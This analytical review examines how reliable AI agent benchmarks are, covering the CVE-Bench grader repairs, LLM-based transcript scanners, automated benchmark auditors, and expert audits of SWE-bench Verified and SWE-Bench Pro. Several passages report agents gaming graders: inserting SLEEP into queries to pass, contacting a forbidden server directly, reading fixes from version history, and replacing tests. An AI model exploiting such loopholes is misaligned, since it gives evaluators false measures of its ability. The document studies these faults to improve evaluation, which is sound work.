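Zhu and colleagues also report that ABC reduced the overestimation of performance on CVE-Bench by 33%. This number is the change in agents' success rate after the team repaired the grader, and doesn't measure how many faults the checklist catches.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) describes 40 tasks, each built around a severe vulnerability in a web application. An agent passes if it achieves one of several specified kinds of attack. In one kind, the attacker sends a query that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is true, then learns the answer from the delay. The grader checked for this attack by looking for the command SLEEP in the database log. But the command can appear in the log without the database running it, so agents could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. This fault raised the measured success rate by 32.5%, which is equivalent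 to 13 of the 40 tasks and is apparently the source of the 33%.

Another kind of attack tricks the application into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed this test so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug. In fact, the agents could contact the server directly, without attacking the application. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

Both repairs were worthwhile, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. But the 33% measures the size of one bug, so the same checklist would have produced a different number if the original grader had been better or worse.

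The 32.5-point overestimate also can't apply to the benchmark's first published results, because *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists success rates of between 7% and 12.5% for the original CVE-Bench in March 2025. Zhu and colleagues describe the case as improving a benchmark during development, so the number may come from an unpublished version or a stronger agent.

The two projects share authors, including Yuxuan Zhu and Antony Kellermann, so the people who applied the checklist had inside knowledge of the benchmark. An outsider using the same checklist might have missed the SLEEP bug. The item that Zhu and colleagues cite for this bug requires the grader to recognize every result that a successful agent could produce. It is meant to prevent graders from failing good attempts, but the SLEEP bug caused the opposite error by letting bad attempts pass. The team may have examined the grader because of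 this item, but recognizing the bug required knowledge of how databases log queries.

According to *CyberEvolver*, version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included the repairs that came out of ABC, and version 2.1.0 changed another success criterion, so that an agent has to run code on the target rather than just upload a file. *CyberEvolver* also lists a 90% score for GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026 that still used version 1.0. That score shouldn't be compared with scores from later versions, even though they are all called CVE-Bench scores.

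### Satisfied items that hid a fault

Zhu and colleagues publish scores for the ten benchmarks on the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, where τ-Bench gets 100% for task validity. In the detailed assessment, it gets one point for a verified answer key because its own paper describes manual verification, and another because the paper describes checking that each task is solvable. Kirgis and colleagues later found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, including nine answer keys that contradict the airline's policy. Unless the tasks had changed a great deal in between, the verification was done but didn't work.

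SWE-bench Verified also scores 100% for task validity, including a point for keeping the answers out of the agent's reach. CAISI later searched transcripts and found agents reading the fixes in newer versions of the code. An assessor who checked only whether the agent could open the answer folder would have missed this, because the fixes were in the project's own version history.

Some of the scores are hard to reconcile. WebArena lost a point for task validity because a do-nothing agent could pass about 4% of its tasks, but τ-Bench kept the same point although a do-nothing agent could pass 38%. The main text criticizes WebArena for using a model judge without validating it, but the appendix awards it the point for validation. SWE-bench Verified gets a point for verified tests, even though the explanation for that score is that its paper mentions no verification process. If the checklist's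 own developers apply it this unevenly, other people are unlikely to apply it consistently.

The checklist totals also don't reliably reflect how wrong a benchmark's scores are, because every item within a part has equal weight. SWE-Lancer has a total of 61.3, slightly higher than SWE-bench Verified's 60.3. Yet an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing any work, while the weak tests that Zhu and colleagues discuss inflate SWE-bench Verified results by only about 2%.

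### Which items a newcomer could confirm

The items differ in how much skill they require. The table sorts some of them by what an evaluator has to do to answer them.

| What the evaluator has to do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Look something up | The builders state tool versions; the instructions give the answer format; the results include confidence intervals |
| Run a simple test | The reference solution passes; a do-nothing agent fails; repeated tests give the same verdict |
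| Judge whether something is good enough | The tests cover the important cases; the instructions are unambiguous; nobody could guess the answer |

A newcomer can look up most of the 13 reporting items. These reveal little about whether a particular score is right, but they make it easier for other people to find out. For example, the appendix of *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies ABC to an evaluation of research agents and identifies one main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. Disclosing this is useful, but anyone who reads the list could easily spot such an omission.

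Simple tests are the most useful for the effort they take. An evaluator can run an agent that does nothing without knowing anything about airlines, and a score of 38% would immediately show that something was wrong. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, included the score of a trivial agent, in this case a search engine. A written reminder to run such a test could plausibly have helped even expert builders.

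Most of the remaining items tell an evaluator what to check but not how to recognize a problem. Telling him to check that instructions are unambiguous doesn't help much if he can't see the second meaning, and CORE-Bench's developers failed to foresee several valid readings of their own questions. It is just as hard to judge whether test cases are adequate. The tests for one SWE-bench task checked how a function handled missing data when both inputs had gaps in the same places, but not when only one input had gaps, so a faulty repair passed. A newcomer could confirm that tests for missing data existed, but would have to understand the function to notice the untested case.

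A newcomer can check a simple rule for keeping the agent away from the answers, such as turning off the internet. But the answers on SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified leaked despite a password and a separate container, and finding those leaks required someone to think about how an agent might get around those barriers.

Even a reporting item can require skill, such as the one that calls for a numerical estimate of how flaws affect the score. Zhu and colleagues give a model answer for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, where 11.65% of the answer keys in a checked sample were wrong. They estimate the true success rate as *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, where *e* is the share of wrong keys and *p* is the recorded score. A recorded score of 70% gives an estimate of about 65%.

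The formula assumes that recorded passes and recorded failures are equally likely to be mistakes. That seems unlikely, since a correct answer will usually fail against a wrong answer key, but an incorrect answer will seldom match it. If wrong keys cause only false failures, and the agent does as well on the affected tasks as on the others, the true rate is *p*/(1 − *e*), or about 79%. An evaluator who copied the model answer could therefore satisfy the checklist item and still adjust the score in the wrong direction.

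### Checklists with other aims

ABC is mostly about whether the recorded result is right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about an ability such as reasoning. A benchmark can have a perfect answer key and still lack construct validity, for instance if it is presented as a test of reasoning but mostly tests arithmetic.

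Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and about half gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Bean and colleagues turned these findings into eight recommendations with 27 checklist items. They recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix and explaining each skipped item, since practical trade-offs will sometimes prevent a benchmark from satisfying every item.

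Several checklist items would help catch spurious results. Builders should assess whether a required answer format affects performance, validate any program that extracts answers from replies, and test for contamination. They should also analyze common failures and check whether these have causes other than a lack of the intended ability. This last item covers much of what an experienced evaluator does with a strange score, but it doesn't explain how to do it.

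To illustrate the list, Bean and colleagues applied it to GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. They judged it generally valid but recommended adding a marker string, keeping some questions private, and doing an error analysis, which its builders had not done. Because the problems require reading comprehension as well as reasoning, they also recommended measuring how much each contributes.

The review also gives some idea of how consistently experts answer written questions about benchmarks. For each of 46 papers, two reviewers matched to the paper's field independently answered 30 questions with fixed options. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. These were the review's questions rather than the items on the final checklist,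 but many covered the same topics.

Government guidance is broader and less specific. In January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, an initial draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In August, NIST released a draft of a separate framework. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it helps organizations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

 

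In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks, and it covers some faults that ABC leaves out, such as subtle refusals and providers that serve a degraded version of a model. It recommends checking for a degraded model by running a few tasks first and comparing the results with published scores.

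The document does not cover how to interpret results, and refers readers to ABC and the NIST draft for agent evaluations. It also recommends reading transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs." An evaluator who followed this advice closely would have the same bias that METR acknowledged in its own work.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) replaces some yes-or-no items with open questions. Before a run, evaluators state which checks confirmed that the tasks, scoring code and metrics were ready, and whether they wrote down the results they expected. Open questions are harder to answer carelessly than checkboxes, and recording expectations makes an odd score easier to notice later.

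### Is it enough to record known faults?

One argument against checklists is that they only record faults experts have already found. ABC's appendix gives this some support. Zhu and colleagues highlight six findings from the ten benchmarks, and five involve a checklist item that the appendix traces at least partly to problems with the same benchmark. For instance, the item about trivial changes to a database comes from τ-Bench, which then fails it. Finding these faults again is weak evidence that the checklist would work on a benchmark its authors had never studied.

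The list has no item on refusals, so a benchmark could satisfy ABC and still count a model's refusals as inability, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that more capable agents may create problems it doesn't address.

A checklist is meant to record known faults, because new teams keep repeating them. KernelBench left correct results in the graphics chip's memory, SWE-Lancer left its tests where agents could replace them, and SWE-bench Verified left fixes in the code's history. Each team exposed something the agent should not have been able to reach. A team that has never made this mistake may not think to look for it, and reading one line on a list takes almost no time.

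This reply is convincing for checks that are easy to run but also easy to forget, such as running a do-nothing agent. It is less convincing when a known fault takes a new form. The assessors gave SWE-bench Verified its point for isolation even though they had the relevant item in front of them. They knew that answers can leak but did not recognize this particular leak.

Some checklist items also describe a way of searching rather than a particular fault, and the objection doesn't account for them. Investigating odd results in pilot runs can expose a problem that nobody has seen before, and Zhu and colleagues found the open server on CVE-Bench by following up on suspiciously consistent passes. But these items rely most heavily on the evaluator, who has to decide which results are odd and what might explain them.

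Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bean and colleagues tested whether evaluators find more faults with their checklist than without it. The CVE-Bench figures compare a benchmark before and after repairs, so they don't show what the same experts would have found by reading the code and transcripts for the same time.

A controlled comparison would be fairly simple to design, and medical researchers have run trials of their own checklists. Evaluators could examine benchmarks with known faults, with a randomly chosen half of the evaluators using the checklist and both groups having the same amount of time. The researchers would count the faults found and the false alarms. The checklist should omit some of the faults, because people who have ticked every item may stop looking. The trial should also report results for newcomers and experienced evaluators separately, since a reminder that helps newcomers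 may already be familiar to experts.

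## Can software apply the checks?

Mohl and colleagues tested whether a program can apply a checklist on its own, not whether a checklist helps human evaluators. They took the 30 validity items in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and decided which of them a language model could check by reading transcripts. They then wrote rubrics for four kinds of fault and compared the resulting scanners with human graders. This is close to a direct test of how much of an evaluator's skill can be written down as rules. If a rubric contained everything an evaluator needs to know, a capable model that followed it should reach the same verdicts as a careful person.

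### Which items suit a transcript scanner

| Suitability for transcript scanning | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Well suited | 11 | Required tools stay available; the agent can't reach the answers; nobody could pass by guessing |
| Possible, but other methods may be better | 11 | The answer key is right; every task is solvable; the tests cover edge cases |
| Unsuitable | 8 | The builders state tool versions; a reference solver exists; the answer key includes every valid final state |

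Some of the unsuitable items, such as whether the builders stated a tool's version, are among the easiest for a person to confirm. Others concern things a transcript usually doesn't contain, like the final state of a database. For the middle group, a transcript can give grounds for suspicion, as when a reasonable solution fails the tests, but someone still has to inspect the tests.

Mohl and colleagues chose some of the 11 well-suited items, merged those that overlapped, and built four scanners. The scanners look for access to the answers, failures of required tools or outside services, tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and instructions that leave the answer format unclear. Each scanner gives a score from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or 3 counts as a flag.

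### How the scanners compared with people

Five people graded a development set of transcripts, which the researchers used to refine the scanners' prompts. Real faults were rare in this set, so the researchers also created some, for example by disabling a tool or deleting the required format from the instructions. They then froze the prompts and ran the scanners on new transcripts from five benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and CVE-Bench. People checked 742 of the verdicts. The researchers deliberately included a high share of flagged transcripts in this sample, then reweighted the results to represent the full set.

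Each scanner ran on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, sensitivity is the share of real faults the scanner flagged, specificity is the share of sound transcripts it did not flag, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

| Scanner | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
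| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Access to answers | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Access to answers | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
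| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The guessing scanner did best, at least with GPT-5.4. Guessing is probably the easiest of the four faults to judge from a rubric because it depends largely on how many plausible answers a question has, which is usually clear from the question.

The tool failure scanner did worst with both models. GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the real failures, but only 16% of its flags were right. Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%, and its flags had almost no relation to human judgments of the failures' severity. Mohl and colleagues suggest that the scanner lacked enough information about each benchmark's intended design. Commands often fail in agent transcripts, sometimes because the task is designed that way. GPT-5.4 often flagged the errors caused by CORE-Bench's deliberately missing packages, while Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompt, identified them as part of the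 task.

The scanner's prompt shows how hard it is to turn this distinction into a general rule. It instructs the model to treat a "command not found" message as a sign that the command line is working correctly, and missing packages as a configuration issue rather than a tool failure. This rule is right for CORE-Bench, but it would miss a real fault in the security benchmark that Transluce repaired. The opposite rule would catch that fault but raise false alarms throughout CORE-Bench.

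The scanner for leaked answers had a similar problem. It flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because an attacker's task is to find information the target is supposed to protect. In a simulated customer service conversation, GPT-5.4 gave the maximum score of 3 to a message that revealed which order contained a tablet, as if it were a leaked answer. The human grader and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 0.

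Some of these figures are uncertain. The people who graded the test set could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their verdicts toward it. A transcript counts as sound if both the graders and the scanner missed its fault, which makes the scanner look more sensitive than it is. The graders also reasonably disagreed about what counted as a fault. The tool failure results rest on only ten confirmed cases, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 42% to 100%. Its low precision is better established, with an interval of 7% to 27%.

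Even so, the scanners found real problems. They rediscovered that agents could read future fixes in SWE-bench Verified, and they exposed faults in CORE-Bench that the researchers believe nobody had reported, such as answers written in the plotting code. They also found a CORE-Bench question where the grader rejected "light blue" because the expected answer was "blue."

### What a flag is worth

GPT-5.4 catches 74% of real tool failures and correctly clears 89% of sound transcripts, but five out of six of its flags are wrong because tool failures are rare. Its precision implies that about 28 in every 1,000 transcripts had one.

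| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool failure | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| No tool failure | 107 | 865 | 972 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

The scanner flags 74% of the 28 real failures, which is about 21. It also wrongly flags 11% of the other 972 transcripts, which is about 107. So only about 21 of the 128 flags (16%) are correct.

Even if the scanner caught all 28 failures, its precision would rise only to 21%. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of sound transcripts rather than 11%, precision would rise to about 68%. Precision also depends on how common failures are. If 200 of the 1,000 transcripts had a real failure, the same scanner would raise 148 true flags and 88 false ones, for a precision of 63%. Precision measured on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to precision on another.

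The flags still help a person decide which transcripts to read. Someone who read 128 transcripts at random would find only three or four with a real tool failure, whereas the 128 flagged ones contain 21. The flags are much less useful for estimating how common a fault is. The raw flag rate is 12.8%, more than four times the true rate of tool failures. An evaluator can correct for the false flags, but a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. The corrected estimate is 2.8% if the specificity is 89%, but about 1.2% if it is 88% and 4.3% if it is 90%.

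### How many clean transcripts are enough

To show that a fault affects fewer than 5% of transcripts, an evaluator needs more clean transcripts if the reader or scanner misses more faults. The earlier figures of 75 transcripts for a person and 120 for a scanner assumed that a person catches 80% of faults and a scanner 50%. Mohl and colleagues described the 50% as conservative, but five of the eight combinations of scanner and model in their test fell below it. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of unclear answer formats, which would raise the number needed to about 240, and Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% of tool failures, which would raise it to about 350. The 80% for human readers is also an assumption rather than a measurement.

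The calculation assumes there are no false flags, so a person has to review each flag and dismiss the wrong ones. GPT-5.4's tool failure scanner would raise about 13 false flags in 120 sound transcripts. The calculation also treats transcripts as independent. Seventy-five attempts at 15 tasks are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 75 tasks, because a fault in the environment or grader is usually specific to a task. If 5% of a large benchmark's tasks are faulty, a random choice of 15 will miss all of them 46% of the time.

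Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes far more work than running it. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed cases of a fault. If 10% of transcripts have the fault, someone has to grade 1,000 transcripts to find that many. At the tool failure rate above, they would have to grade about 3,600. The test set contained 62 confirmed cases of access to answers, 20 of unclear formats, 19 of guessing and 10 of tool failure.

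### Auditors that read the task files

A transcript shows what happened in one attempt, but the mistake that caused it may be in the instructions, the reference solution or the grader. Three other projects in 2026 used language models to read these files directly.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment description in a single prompt and has it look for contradictions among them. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers later confirmed. The developers and nine subject experts had missed all 12 in several rounds of review. In one task, the instructions specified one data file, but the reference solution used another. In another, the instructions called for a list of drugs in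 SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checked for the drugs' ordinary names.

Tu and colleagues think experts miss such faults because people who have built a solution tend to treat their own choices as obvious and forget to write them down. A model that reads the files without this background can't fill in what is missing, so the contradiction is easier for it to find. The same lack of background hurt the tool failure scanner, which couldn't distinguish deliberate obstacles from accidental ones without information about what the builders intended.

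*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, is an agent that can search a benchmark's files and run commands. The tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged 25.7% as having a major fault, meaning that even an expert couldn't reliably tell from the instructions what the tests would accept. The flagged share ranged from 13% for mathematics to 42% for safety and alignment benchmarks.

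Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, mainly wanted to generate graders automatically. To judge the results, they needed to know which existing graders to trust, so they audited those too. Their auditor reads a grader's code and writes attempts that should barely fail or barely pass, and the researchers run the grader on them. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task, the audit confirmed a fault in 27 of the 82 tasks tested. One grader gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer." Another accepted a survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

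The three projects checked their findings in different ways.

| Study | How the researchers checked the findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Compared them with experts' corrections to 50 biology tasks | Five models together found 20 of 24 faults; the best single model found 13 |
| Wang and colleagues | Reviewed 56 major findings by hand | 73% right, 91% at least partly right |
| Wang and colleagues | Compared them with the maintainers' own repairs to Terminal-Bench 2 | Found 14 of 21 faults |
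| Zhang and colleagues | Ran 70 counterexamples against the real graders | 36 confirmed, 2 refuted, 32 without a clear result |

These rates are much higher than the 12% to 16% precision of the tool failure scanner, but a contradiction between two files is easier to confirm than a judgment about why an attempt failed. The human reviewers of Auto Benchmark Audit also looked at findings from only 12 well-known benchmarks. If the 73% rate held everywhere, the share of tasks with a major fault would fall from 25.7% to roughly 19%, or somewhat more because many tasks had several findings. But it may not hold for less familiar benchmarks. The tool flagged 195 of 200 tasks in a medical benchmark called ClinBench and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. Such a result could come from one mistake shared across the tasks, or from an auditor that misinterpreted the whole benchmark, as the leaked-answer scanner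 did on CVE-Bench.

BenchGuard's high recall on the biology tasks came with many extra findings to review. The five models produced 383 findings for 50 tasks, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues sorted through these in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real faults, covering five separate problems. Most of the rest were warnings, matters of scientific preference or minor clarifications. One likely fault was a reference solution that dropped two samples, a step missing from the task instructions. All five models flagged it, and the experts had missed it. Running all five models cost less than $15, so the main burden is the time people spend on the findings.

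### Who checks the scanner?

A scanner is also a kind of evaluation. Its model can misread its rubric, and its accuracy is measured against human labels that may be wrong. If evaluators need a scanner because they can't trust a benchmark's grader, they seem to need another check on the scanner, and then a check on that. The worry is greater when the scanner and the tested agent are similar models, since they might share a blind spot.

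One reply is that checking a specific reported fault is much easier for a person than searching for faults from scratch. When BenchGuard reports that the instructions name one file and the solution reads another, a reader can open both files and check. This review can catch false alarms, but it won't find faults the scanner missed, so a scan that reports nothing doesn't show that the evaluation is sound. Mohl and colleagues themselves doubt that a scanner could prove an evaluation free of faults.

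A list of faults compiled independently of an audit helps show how many the audit misses. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 chose their repairs without seeing the audit by Wang and colleagues, so the audit's failure to find 7 of the 21 faults measures what it misses. The 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench can't be used this way because BenchGuard found them. The share that each model finds again shows how the models differ, but not how many faults they all overlook. Independent lists are scarce because the people best able to write one are usually the benchmark's authors, who may have the same blind spots that caused the faults.

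Zhang and colleagues went furthest toward stopping the regress. Their auditor reported 723 suspected faults in Agents' Last Exam. A second model then tried to refute each one, counting any doubt as a refutation, and 158 survived. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of these. Running a counterexample can confirm a fault without another model, for example by showing that a grader gives full marks to random numbers. Of the 38 counterexamples with a clear result, 36 confirmed the fault, so findings that survived the second model were very likely to be right. However, the researchers didn't run counterexamples for the rejected findings, so the study doesn't show how many real faults the second model rejected.

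The auditor had misread the code or invented a number in only 4% of the rejected findings. In 83%, the second model classified the supposed fault as part of the intended design or as less serious than the auditor had thought. The auditor could read the code accurately and still misjudge what the builders wanted. The tool failure scanner went wrong in a similar way.

Running an attempt shows whether the grader accepts it, but someone still has to decide whether it deserved to pass. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues mechanically shortened or damaged the reference solutions, for example by deleting a line or changing a number, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions. The researchers examined those 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the deleted line had only printed a message. The other ten exposed real faults in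 the tests, so the raw count of 44 overstates how weak the tests are. The checking ends with a human judgment about what the task requires, which is a much smaller and more definite question than whether the benchmark can be trusted.

Another safeguard is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it. Zhang and colleagues gave their auditor a correct grader and one with a planted fault. It reported nothing on the first and found the fault in the second. Two graders are too few to show much, and planted faults can be unrealistically obvious. Mohl and colleagues had the opposite problem when they secretly gave agents the correct answers to some tasks. The agents often did the work honestly anyway, or used the answer without leaving a clear sign of it, so a scanner had little to find in the transcript.

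### Would better models and more context close the gap?

Mohl and colleagues used mid-range models, did not systematically improve their prompts, and regard their results as a reasonable lower bound. Stronger models have come out since. These are good reasons to expect better scanners, but the 2026 studies suggest that the choice of model may matter less than what information the model has about the benchmark.

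Some of the knowledge that software lacks is already written down, and supplying it can help a great deal. In the experiments with generated graders, one task involved an airline customer with silver membership who wanted to use all her free baggage allowance. Without the airline's policy, Claude Code wrote a grader that expected no free bags and rejected a correct booking. When it had access to a library of domain rules and some advice on writing graders, it found a rule that tied the allowance to membership, and its grader accepted the booking.

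More information can also make the result worse. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent three aids for writing graders: the rule library, a list of the evidence the grader would receive, and nine principles, such as making each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. They measured the graders' agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

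| Aids given to the agent | Agreement on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Evidence list and rule library | 0.25 |
| Evidence list and principles | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.79 |

When the agent had the library but not the principles, it wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts. These are mostly single runs, and two runs of the same setup differed by up to 0.08, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.47 may be largely run-to-run variation. The fall to 0.25 is too large for that. Adding agents' own work as evidence also had mixed effects in BenchGuard. With full programs, GPT-5.4 found 83% of the ScienceAgentBench faults, up from 58%, but on the biology tasks, where only summaries were available, two of the five models found fewer of the experts' corrections than they had without the summaries.

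Auto Benchmark Audit reports a more favorable result for transcripts. When its auditor read them along with the files of SWE-bench Verified, 23 of 25 sampled findings were right, compared with 41 of 56 from files alone. The samples came from different sets of benchmarks, so the transcripts may not explain the whole difference. On benchmarks audited both ways, only 53% of the major faults found with transcripts also counted as major without them. Wang and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that auditing the files alone is robust, but it could as easily be a reason for caution, since almost half of the major findings depended on which evidence the auditor saw, or on chance.

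Other missing knowledge may not be written down anywhere. Whether a missing package is a fault in CORE-Bench depends on what the benchmark's builders decide it should measure. They could state that decision in one sentence, and a scanner given the sentence would probably stop flagging most package errors. A scanner for one fault in one benchmark can be very accurate, as Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner for Cybench was. But a person has to learn the benchmark well enough to write the definitions, and has to redo that work when the benchmark or the agents change.

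Context won't settle every case. The human grader and both scanners were equally unsure about the CVE-Bench attempt that relied on a remembered secret key. Context also can't reveal a loophole that no agent used in the transcripts. To find such loopholes, Mohl and colleagues suggest running agents instructed to cheat, because their scanners flagged more transcripts when a model tried to get around a task. Such an agent could expose an open answer file that other agents had ignored, but an evaluator would still need the original transcripts to tell whether the loophole had affected any reported score.

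## How reliable is expert judgment about evaluation results?

Scanners are evaluated against human verdicts, so it matters how often the experts are right. SWE-bench is a good test case because several groups of experts have judged the same tasks since 2024.

### Screening SWE-bench by hand

The tests that grade a SWE-bench task come from the change that originally fixed the bug. Developers wrote them to confirm that particular fix, so they may reject other fixes that work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, tested them on tasks that its own staff had carefully labeled, and gave them detailed feedback. Three developers then independently rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 for how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI discarded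 a task if any of them gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including many sound ones. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

The developers often disagreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses their ratings, which OpenAI published. For 65% of the tasks, all three agreed on whether the description was adequate, and for 58% they agreed on whether the tests were fair. If the ratings had been random, with the same share of complaints, all three would have agreed about the tests for between a quarter and a third of the tasks.

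Even unanimous verdicts could be wrong. All three developers had accepted the tests for about 660 tasks, but two researchers from the 2026 study reviewed those tasks and threw out 148 (22%), mainly because the tests required an exact error message that wasn't in the task description.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain wrote in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that they were "confident" that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They had read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated to the whole benchmark. They thought they had judged the tasks strictly enough for their estimate to be an upper bound.

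### OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

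That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain's range was therefore too low even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit were all sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still repeats the estimate of 5% to 10%.

Some of the faults look easy to spot. One task is to make a program called pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. A reader could discover this by comparing the first lines of the tests with the description, yet none of the three developers rated it a serious problem.

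By a rough calculation, each of the three original reviewers must have missed about 40% of the faults for so many to survive, assuming that all their complaints were right and that they overlooked faults independently. More likely, some faults were hard for all three to see, in which case a fourth reviewer with the same training would have helped less than one might expect.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI may have misjudged the tasks, but in one case the model's reasoning mentioned the version of Django, a web framework, that had introduced a parameter the tests required and the task description didn't mention. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the wording of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified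 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### Five months of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI said it preferred SWE-Bench Pro because contamination seemed rarer and milder there. It gave no figures for the quality of the new benchmark's tests, although bad tests were one of its two objections to the old benchmark.

The next day, an outside auditor who had reviewed 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks with Claude's help urged developers not to switch to the benchmark. The auditor complained most often that the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer because they came from a version of the software in which "is not one of" behaved like "is one of."

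In May, the company Datacurve reported that SWE-Bench Pro's graders were wrong on about a third of the trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to look for faults. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the projects' history.

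In July, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could access the code and run tests investigated each task repeatedly, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

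The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, but OpenAI's figure measures only how often the engineers' choices overlapped with the category of fault that the agents had chosen. The engineers often chose several categories for one task, which makes an overlap more likely. The reviews disagreed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

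Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so any faults in the other 445 went uncounted. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken, but they were given none. The true share of broken tasks could therefore be higher or lower than 30%.

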